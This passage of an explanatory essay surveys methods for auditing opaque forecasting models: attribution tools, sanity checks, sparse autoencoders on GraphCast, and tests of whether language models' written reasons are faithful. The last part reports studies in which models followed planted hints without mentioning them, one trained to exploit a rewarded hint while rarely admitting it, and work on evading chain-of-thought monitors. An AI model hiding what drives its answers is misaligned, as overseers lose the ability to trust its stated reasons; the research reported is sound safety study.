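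Scores called SHAP values may or may not take the correlation between inputs into account. Lundberg and Lee defined the values with the correlation kept, then suggested assuming independence to make them easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think this shortcut is right and the definition is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a catalogue of four different quantities that people call Shapley values.

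### Integrated gradients

With access to a network's weights, an auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. A gradient only describes the effect of small changes around an input's current value. Suppose a forecast rises from 0% to 100% as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 100% for larger values. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input is responsible for the whole forecast.

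Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and the method moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x. The credit of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the credit is 2 × ½ = 1. The credits always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are usually enough.

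The baseline affects every score. An input that equals its baseline scores zero, because the first factor is zero. If the baseline for a weather model is the average atmosphere, an average pressure reading scores zero even if a small change in it would greatly change the forecast.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which their method, integrated gradients, disagrees with Shapley values. The output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit because it is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input ½ because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. They admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

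Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. Such a proof shows which method follows from certain conditions, but the user still has to decide whether those conditions suit the question.

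### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about credits than about what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes giving the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. To find it, a program looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, the paper suggests adding up the changes in all inputs after dividing each one by how much that input typically varies. This measure tends to change only a few inputs, which makes the result easy to state.

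The measure of distance can decide the answer. Suppose a company has a Z-score of 1.48 and wants to reach 1.81, the edge of Altman's distress zone. It could raise its earnings by 10% of its assets or its sales by 33% of its assets, since 3.3 × 0.10 and 1.0 × 0.33 both come to 0.33. In raw numbers the change in earnings is smaller. But if earnings typically vary by 0.05 between companies and sales by 0.5, the change in earnings is 2 typical steps and the change in sales only 0.66, so the explanation will recommend more sales. (Either change would improve the score, but whether it would save the company is a separate question about the world.)

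The paper tested the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which proved that the network's output depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but this didn't prove that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual shows only one way to change the output.

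With images, the smallest change that alters a model's output is often a faint pattern that people can't see and that no real photograph would contain. The paper concludes that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for this kind of data.

| Tool | Question it answers | What the user has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which simple formula matches the model near this input? | How near |
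| Shapley values | How do the inputs share the gap between this forecast and the average? | How to fill in missing inputs |
| Integrated gradients | How much does each input add on a straight path from the baseline? | The baseline |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would alter the forecast? | How to measure distance |

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test tools that score every pixel of an image and display the scores as a picture. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and compared the picture after each step with the original. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise images with shuffled labels, so it learned no real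 connection between the two.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, a tool that uses the last image-processing layer, changed substantially in both tests. Two popular tools, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, produced almost the same picture however many layers the researchers scrambled. Their pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. An auditor who saw the outline of a bird might conclude that the network had recognised the bird, although the tool would have drawn almost the same outline for a network that had learned nothing.

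With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the researchers scrambled the top layer, but the outline of the bird stayed visible after they had scrambled many more layers. This is partly because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background always keeps its shape.

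Later researchers built on the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies existing tools to respond more strongly to scrambled weights, and *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapts the test to time-series models. The second paper also mentions an objection by Yona and Greenfeld, who found that the test's result depends on the data, so users shouldn't rely on this test alone to compare tools. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a tool can respond to the weights and still describe them wrongly.

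Researchers can test an explanation's accuracy more directly on models whose features they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable models that used at most ten words for any text, and LIME found over 90% of those words. This is good evidence for LIME on simple models, but researchers can't run the same test on an opaque model, because they don't know which features it uses.

### Tools that disagree

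Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled that a past bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six tools, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tabular data, text and images. One network used seven facts about criminal defendants to predict whether a commercial risk score would rate them high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of tools, the two rankings of the seven facts were negatively correlated for several defendants. The tools looked more consistent when the researchers compared only each tool's top five facts, ignoring their order, but two random choices of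 five out of seven would share 71% on average. On news articles, most pairs of tools gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time.

On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored individual pixels, and their scores had a correlation of 0.001.

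Some of this disagreement is expected. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Plain gradients measure how steeply the output responds to an input, while the multiplied versions also count how large the input is. In the Z-score, earnings have the steepest effect, at 3.3, so plain gradients correctly rank them first. But for a company with earnings of 2% of assets and sales of 150%, earnings contribute only 0.07 to the score and sales contribute 1.5, so the multiplied versions are also right to rank sales above earnings.

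Disagreement between explanation tools becomes a problem when people choose a tool without asking which question they need to answer. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or didn't know how to decide.

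*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the tools for scoring inputs agree more. This removes the need to choose between conflicting scores, but the agreement doesn't confirm that the scores are correct, because the developer trained the model to produce it.

### What the credits cannot settle

Suppose a model forecasts a patient's risk of death from body temperature alone, and the average forecast is 30%. One patient is at 35 °C and another at 40 °C, and the model gives both a risk of 50%. Temperature is the only input, so it gets credit for the whole difference from the average, which is 20 percentage points for each patient. Yet a higher temperature would lower the first patient's forecast and raise the second's. A third patient, at 38.5 °C, has a forecast of 30%, so temperature gets zero credit, although the forecast would rise if the fever got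 worse.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every tool that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A tool is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the forecast and the average forecast over the baseline cases. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own effect.

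Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the forecast rises or falls as one input increases slightly, and decides by any rule that uses only the credits. Let s be the auditor's chance of being right about a rising model and t the chance of being right about a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem states that

s + t ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves this, with ½ and ½. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as a forecast that responds to an input and one that doesn't.

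The proof constructs models for which the rule fails. If the type of model is flexible enough, then for any behaviour near the patient and any number, some model behaves that way near the patient while the input receives that number as its credit. We construct this model by leaving the forecasts for similar patients alone and changing those for very different patients, which changes the average and therefore the credit. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this, but linear formulas are not, and most tools give correct answers for them.

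A worst case may be rare among models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well the tools identified which direction to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no tool did much better than guessing on images. The networks were small, and the image tests changed one pixel at a time, which few users would care about.

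The theorem refutes a common way of reading Shapley values, but it doesn't show that they are miscalculated. The credit of 20 points is the correct difference between the patient's forecast and the average. As an example of the misreading, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The third patient's temperature shows why that doesn't follow.

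*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scoring inputs one by one fails even for very simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated, and proves that scoring them in groups can work. Scored together, the two river gauges get a credit of 1 under either calculation, which avoids the dispute over missing readings. The user then knows that the forecast depends on the gauges, but not which one it depends on.

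### Whether explanations help people find errors

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same model predictions, but only some participants saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

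People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its advice significantly more than the others did, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't.

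The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the model's. The participants were members of the public, so specialists might do better. They also saw a formula instead of scores from an attribution tool, which makes the result more worrying because the formula was the whole model.

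Ribeiro and colleagues had more encouraging results. They deliberately built a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they saw which parts of each picture LIME had highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without the highlighting, but the change is large.

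The two studies probably differ in their results because the models made different kinds of errors. The wolf classifier used an obviously wrong feature, so showing the feature exposed the fault. The apartment model used sensible features but failed on unusual cases, and its formula didn't show which cases were unusual.

### Using scores to choose experiments

Defenders of these tools can therefore make a modest case that they help find faults worth investigating. In another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people with no training in machine learning read LIME's explanations of the newsgroup classifier and marked words it shouldn't use. After three rounds, each with new participants who took under four minutes on average, the retrained classifiers were more accurate on the web pages. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside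 other checks.

Scoring inputs works better for raising suspicions than for removing them. If an explanation highlights the word "Posting", the auditor can delete the word and see whether the output changes. If no suspicious input scores highly, the model may still depend on one, because its credit may be small or shared with other inputs. Developers can also build a model so that tools such as LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of it.

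A narrower question can often be answered reliably. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients always reveal whether a sufficiently small change in an input affects the output. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on changed inputs directly. If an input can't affect the forecast faster than a known rate L, then the chance that n random queries within a distance δ will detect an effect of at least ε is

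1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point in the forecast when one input moves by up to 5%. Testing every combination of ten inputs takes about 20,000 queries, which is practical for many models. Thirty inputs would take about two trillion, so the auditor has to decide beforehand which inputs to test together.

Attribution scores can help with that decision, but the test of the kidney network with shifted blood test times showed that they aren't always necessary. The auditor still has to change the input in ways that could really occur, which is harder when the information is spread over the whole input, as in the X-ray study of race.

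## Reading internal features and stated reasons

An auditor who has a network's weights can examine its internal calculations. GraphCast, the Google DeepMind weather model that did well on the Dubai storm, converts the state of the atmosphere into 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe. It updates these numbers, called activations, through 16 layers, then forecasts the weather six hours later. Researchers can record the activations at any layer, look for recognisable features in them, and change them partway through a forecast.

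Many language models write down reasons for their forecasts, so people can read these as well as the models' internal features. It is fairly easy to find a plausible account of a forecast in either the features or the stated reasons, but much harder to show that the forecast depends on it.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. If the probe is right on new cases, the activations contain information about the concept. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes a 2021 paper by McGrath and colleagues, who used probes to find when and where human chess concepts appear in AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself.

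A probe may recover a concept from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that concept to make its forecast. Suppose a flood model stores the reading of an upstream river gauge as a₁ and that of a downstream gauge as a₂, and its forecast is a₁. A probe can recover the downstream reading perfectly from a₂, although the forecast doesn't depend on a₂. If the two gauges always agree, a probe could also recover the downstream reading from a₁, even if the model had never stored that reading. An intervention can show which stored value the forecast depends on, because setting a₁ to zero changes the forecast and setting a₂ to zero does not.

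The same doubt applies to the probe that recovered patients' race from X-ray networks trained to detect disease. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, because the network may store the concept in a form that the probe can't detect.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. Reading the activations one at a time doesn't work well either, since a single neuron (one of GraphCast's 512 numbers, for example) often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of directions, each a particular combination of neurons, and rebuilds the activations from a few of them:

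v ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …

Here v is the set of activations at one point, b is a fixed offset, each w is a direction and each α measures how active that direction is. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the real ones while keeping nearly all the α at zero. Researchers call each direction a feature, although training alone does not show that the forecast depends on it.

The preference for few active features is an assumption about how networks store information. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations could be 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. An autoencoder limited to one direction will use the third, even if the network stored two separate quantities.

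MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained such autoencoders on GraphCast's activations for four decades of weather. The one they studied most closely had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any point. They compared each feature with a dataset in which people had marked tropical cyclones, using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of flagged points that lie in a cyclone with the share of cyclone points that the detector flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best feature scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. That feature followed individual storms, such as Hurricane Ida in 2021, from one time step to the next.

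The autoencoder helped less with other kinds of weather. A single neuron already scored 0.30 for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. No feature scored above about 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place and stalls the weather around it. GraphCast may still represent blocking through a combination of features.

Two features appeared to track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives as input nor forecasts. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other data, but acknowledge that they show only a correlation. Almost anything with a yearly cycle will correlate with sea ice. A better test would remove the average seasonal pattern and check whether the features still register years with unusually little ice.

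As a check, researchers also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. It too found features with daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data contain those cycles. Finding a seasonal feature is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything. The trained model's features looked more like real weather patterns, while the random copy's mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, but this comparison was made by eye.

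### Changing a feature during a forecast

To find out whether the cyclone feature affects the forecast, MacMillan and Ouellette changed it while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida:

1. They ran the model to layer 8 and used the autoencoder to split the activations into features.
2. They multiplied the cyclone feature by a chosen factor, from 0.5 to 1.5, and left the others alone.
3. They rebuilt the activations and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce.
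4. They let the model finish the step, and repeated the procedure for each of the 40 steps in a ten-day forecast.

Strengthening the feature produced a stronger hurricane and weakening it produced a weaker one. The altered storms kept roughly the same path and died out over land, except at the largest increase, which made the storm grow unrealistically. At moderate settings, the wind speeds still matched the pressure differences around the eye, as physics requires. A feature that only darkened one spot on the pressure map would probably have broken this balance. But the researchers note that the later layers may have repaired an unrealistic change, in which case the balance is better evidence about those layers than about the feature.

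Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder to study seven cyclones that intensified rapidly. They picked one feature associated with convection (rising moist air) and one associated with low-level vorticity (the spin of the air near the surface). To guard against labels that fit by chance, they shifted each feature's footprint around the globe 127 times and required the original position to match the real weather better than the shifted positions did. When they tested the labelling procedure on data with no real matches, it still labelled 2.7% of features.

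Lowering the convection features to their normal level for calm days reduced the forecast storms' deepening (the fall in central pressure as a storm intensifies) by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa), and doing the same with the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Lowering comparison features that were about as active worldwide had an effect of less than 0.1 hPa. Those features are a weak control, because inside the storm they were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so there was hardly anything to remove. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction is a fairer control, but Gu and Last ran it only for the convection features.

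### An important feature with no weather in it

An auditor cannot assume that the features that matter most to a forecast are ones a meteorologist would recognise. GraphCast, for example, uses a mesh of 40,962 points, some of which have long-range connections that others lack. MacMillan and Ouellette found features in the model that stayed on particular mesh points whatever the weather. They called these features spurious and possibly undesirable, but left open whether the features harm the model.

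Gu and Last identified mesh features by rotating the whole atmosphere by between 45 and 270 degrees. A feature that responds to weather should move with it, but six features clearly stayed in place. Removing one of them raised the error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather, by 1.5 metres, or 19% of the normal error. Removing a feature that covered a similar area of land added almost no error. Several of the other mesh features had smaller effects.

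The 19% measures the damage from removing the feature, not the share of the forecast that the feature explains. Later layers were trained with a certain value at those mesh points, and setting it to zero gives them an input that never occurred in training. The damage could therefore be large even if the feature carried no information about the weather. Replacing the feature with its average value instead of zero would help separate the effect of losing information from the effect of the unfamiliar input. Gu and Last suggest that the mesh features may help carry information between regions, but in a preliminary test, removing one of them hardly changed the effects of amplifying the vorticity feature.

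An auditor who lists a model's recognisable features can therefore miss something the forecast depends on. It is also harder to check a model by asking whether its features make physical sense, since a feature can be useful to the network only because of how the network is designed.

### Repairing a forecast through its features

GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast cyclones intensify, so Gu and Last tried amplifying the two storm features. With the best setting for each storm, amplifying the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, and amplifying the vorticity feature by 42%. But they chose those settings after seeing what each storm had done, much like a developer who reports the best of many backtests. They then repeated the comparison, choosing the settings for each storm from the other six.

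| Correction, chosen from the other six storms | Median pressure error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Amplify the convection feature | 7.4 |
| Amplify the vorticity feature | 2.5 |
| Add the average past error to the forecast pressure | 2.3 |

The convection feature now made the forecasts worse. The vorticity feature still helped a great deal, but simply adding the average past error, which requires no knowledge of the network's interior, had a slightly lower median and did best on four of the seven storms. (In favour of the internal method, it changes the whole simulated storm, whereas the simple correction changes only the reported pressure.)

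All seven storms had intensified rapidly, which is when a push towards stronger storms helps. The same setting might worsen forecasts of storms that stayed weak. The error is also measured against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that GraphCast learned from. The correction brings the forecast closer to ERA5, but ERA5 itself greatly understates how strong these storms were, with lowest pressures more than 40 hPa above the best measurements.

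The experiment is more useful as evidence about the model. The vorticity feature's effect was in the same direction in every storm, so an auditor could use it to predict how GraphCast would respond in a new one. The convection feature's effect depended on the storm. Amplifying the feature threefold cut the error by 75% for Hurricane Michael but more than quintupled it for Typhoon Haiyan.

### Different autoencoders, different features

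The features also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same GraphCast layer, changing only the seed. They compared the features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The F1 score of the feature that best matched cyclone positions ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five autoencoders. Its lead over the second-best feature was 0.308 in one autoencoder and 0.027 in another.

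To measure how widely the information was spread, they converted each feature's match with a cyclone property into a share p of the total and computed the effective number of features, 1/Σp². Four features with equal shares give 4. If one has 70% and three have 10% each, the result is about 1.9. For the autoencoder they analysed in most detail, the effective number was about 19 for position, 60 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. An auditor who switches off "the cyclone feature" therefore removes only part of GraphCast's information about cyclones, so a small effect on the forecast wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use that information.

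Liu and colleagues found the same broad pattern in all five trainings. Each property was spread over several features, and the features for position and pressure partly overlapped. They recommend describing the model by this broad pattern instead of relying on individual features. They also found that the best position features in the deeper layers matched the cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position. This fits a model that gradually turns the present weather into a forecast, but it is again a correlation.

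*Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that linear autoencoders of this kind can also merge several physical mechanisms into one feature, and proposes a nonlinear version.

### Beyond weather models

*Dissecting Chronos* (2026) claims to be the first work to apply sparse autoencoders to a general-purpose time-series forecaster. It examined Chronos-T5, an earlier relative of Chronos-2, the model that failed the audit on drugstore sales. Removing features one at a time worsened the forecasts in all 392 trials, as measured by the CRPS, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as sales.

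This perfect result is somewhat doubtful as evidence about particular features, because almost any damage to a trained network will make it worse. The differences between layers are more informative. The most harmful removals were in the middle of the encoder, the part of the model that processes past data. The last encoder layer had features with richer meanings, yet forecasts improved as the researchers removed more of them. In this model, the features that people can name most easily seem to matter least.

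Medical forecasting models have had less of this scrutiny. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports finding no earlier use of sparse autoencoders on clinical models whose data vary over both space and time. It also describes TCAV, an older method intermediate between a probe and a full intervention. TCAV takes a concept defined by people, finds its direction in the activations, and measures how fast the output changes as the activations move in that direction.

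None of this work explains a whole forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette had to add back the part of the activations that their autoencoder couldn't rebuild, and they studied what GraphCast stores at its mesh points but not the signals that pass between them.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that networks seem opaque largely because researchers have used poor tools. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he managed to interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. One of his examples is a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, a combination that seems arbitrary but occurs because the neuron detects pointed shapes.

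Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it would still be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron can play another role in combination with others. GPT-2 XL is also tiny compared with current models. An auditor who wants to rule out a forbidden feature needs a guarantee that the picture is complete, but an incomplete picture can be enough for someone who only wants to find faults.

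### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All of these methods look for concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished the moves it chose from worse alternatives. They kept those that seemed new to human chess and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. Then they showed positions illustrating each concept, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four grandmasters and tested the grandmasters on new positions.

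In November 2026, MIT Technology Review covered this study again in an excerpt from *The Prediction Revolution*, a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. According to a Russian summary, 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), the grandmasters solved more of the puzzles after the lessons, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the idea behind the machine's play. Been Kim, one of the researchers, had earlier worked on the test which found that scrambling networks' weights hardly changed the output of some popular explanation tools. Afterwards she stopped trying to describe whole networks and set out to teach people at least some of what the networks had learned. She borrowed an idea from education research, that of teaching what a student can just manage with help.

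This is good evidence that people can learn something useful from a network's internal features, even unnamed ones. But the study had only four participants, and practice on an unusual kind of puzzle could account for some of their improvement. The test was also easier to set up than it would be for most forecasting models, because AlphaZero is far stronger than any human and can supply the right move for any position. Kim acknowledges that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would hardly be satisfied with a problem-solving method they couldn't explain to colleagues.

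The excerpt also quotes the physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this a dystopia but thinks tools, perhaps neural networks themselves, could break the solutions into pieces that people can follow.

An auditor could adapt the grandmaster experiment to a weather model. Forecasters would study examples of a feature and then predict how amplifying that feature changes the model's forecast on new cases. If their predictions were no better than before they studied the examples, the description they had learned would be of little use, even if it sounded sensible.

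### Testing whether written reasons are faithful

A language model's written reasons are faithful if they correctly describe what its answer depends on. They can fail by leaving out something that affected the answer or by citing something that didn't. Researchers have mostly tested for omissions, by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to answer multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. When these hints pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong option. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported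 a hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

Newer models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often omits something that influenced the answer. Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The researchers asked each question with and without the hint and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

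These rates are corrected for answers that would have changed without the hint. Suppose that, out of 100 questions with four options, 40 answers switch to the hinted option and 6 switch to either of the other two. That is an average of 3 chance switches per option, so about 3 of the 40 switches probably had nothing to do with the hint. If the model mentions the hint in 10 of the 40 cases, the corrected rate is 10/37, or 27%, instead of 25%.

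In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to use the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in most versions of the task it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. So rewarding only the final result doesn't ensure that the written reasons stay complete. A bankruptcy forecaster trained only on its Brier score could likewise learn to use a shortcut without mentioning it.

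These models are well behind those of late 2026, so their rates may not apply today. There is also a dispute about what the rates mean. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so it can leave the hint out of its stated reasoning and still reach the same answer. If a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, those steps have to appear somewhere in the text.

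OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) measured whether a reader of a model's reasoning can predict relevant facts about its behaviour, which is a less demanding standard than faithfulness. It found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor.

Forecasting falls on the less favourable side of Emmons and colleagues' distinction between reasoning a model needs to reach its answer and reasoning that only justifies it. A language model can give a probability that an airline will go bankrupt without writing out any reasoning first, so its stated reasons may be a justification added to a number it would have given anyway. Stated reasons are more likely to affect the forecast in systems that search in several rounds and carry a written summary from one round to the next, as Murphy's does, because the summary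 is an input to the next round. An auditor can edit the summary and see whether the forecast changes.

### Written reasons for forecasts

Few studies seem to have tested whether the reasons AI forecasters give are faithful, and the study of the Frontier run didn't attempt to. Yet the reasons are part of these systems' appeal. The Hindustan Times notes that explaining a forecast helps persuade decision-makers to take it seriously, which would also be true if the reasons were unfaithful.

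Astral Codex Ten published a typical example, in which the blog's author asked a FutureSearch system whether the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes, it gave a 7% chance and four main reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, the project trying to end them has a tight schedule, people may not bother with daily nasal sprays, and the country has no routine survey that could confirm the fall. The system described these as a chain of requirements that all had to be met.

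The reasons are sensible, but they don't determine the forecast. If each of the four requirements had an independent 50% chance of being met, the forecast would be 6%. At 40% each it would be 3%, and at 60% it would be 13%. An auditor could test whether the missing survey affected the forecast by asking the question again with the added assumption that a reliable national survey will exist. If the forecast stayed at 7%, the fourth reason probably had no effect on it.

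A hint experiment would also work for forecasts, with the market price as the hint. The auditor would measure how far the price moves the forecast, then check whether the explanation includes the price as an influence. Because a probability can move by any amount, the auditor has to compare averages over many runs. If forecasts of the same event typically vary by 8 percentage points from run to run, thirty runs with the price and thirty without are enough to reliably detect a shift of about 6 points.

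The Frontier run includes its arithmetic, so an auditor who removed the missing bankruptcy filing from the evidence and reran the system could also check the size of the change. By that arithmetic, the probability at one stage should rise from 8% to about 83%. If it rose by only 5 points, the missing filing would have had some influence, but the published calculation would poorly describe how the system reached its forecast.

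## Whether reliable forecasts need reasons

Someone who doubts a forecaster's written reasons could ignore them and rely on its track record instead. The main argument against doing so has four premises:

1. To rely on a forecast, people need evidence that the forecaster is reliable for the case at hand.
2. A track record gives evidence only about cases similar to those in the record.
3. Which cases are similar depends on the features the forecaster uses.
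4. Nobody knows which features an opaque forecaster uses.

If all four are true, nobody can tell whether the record covers the case at hand, so the record is not enough.

### Evidence about the case at hand

A bank that makes thousands of loans can often do without evidence about each one. Suppose its model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applicants, including 12 of the 50 who recently moved to the country. The error rate is then 24% for these newcomers and 4% for everyone else. The bank can set its interest rates to cover 50 mistakes without knowing whom they affect. But the overall error rate of 5% would mislead a newcomer or a loan officer deciding on a newcomer's application.

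People also have to act when they have no good evidence about any of their options. A doctor who ignores a sepsis alert relies on personal judgement instead, which may have a worse record or none. So in practice the doctor needs evidence that the model does better than the alternative, which is easier to get than evidence that it is right about this patient. That evidence still comes from past patients, so it matters whether this patient is like them.

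### Similar in which respects

A model's record is evidence only about similar cases, but it is less clear which cases are similar, because that depends on the features the model uses. Two patients with the same pneumonia who had their X-rays in different places are alike for a model that uses the appearance of the lungs. They may be very different for a model that relies on the metal marker in the corner of the image, which can vary from place to place.

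Random sampling can make this question unnecessary. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will face, the chance that its average squared error in the test differs from its true average by more than t is at most

2e^(−2nt²)

where n is the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases, the test result is within 0.043 of the true average with 95% confidence, and with 10,000 it is within 0.014. The formula holds for any model, whatever features it uses. So an auditor doesn't need to know the features while new cases keep coming from the same source. The argument against relying on the record only becomes strong when the source changes, for instance because the model moves to a new hospital.

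Even knowing a model's features may not be enough to tell where its forecasts will fail. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia was easy to read, but to see where it would fail, people also had to know about the treatment that produced it.

### Varied tests and partial knowledge

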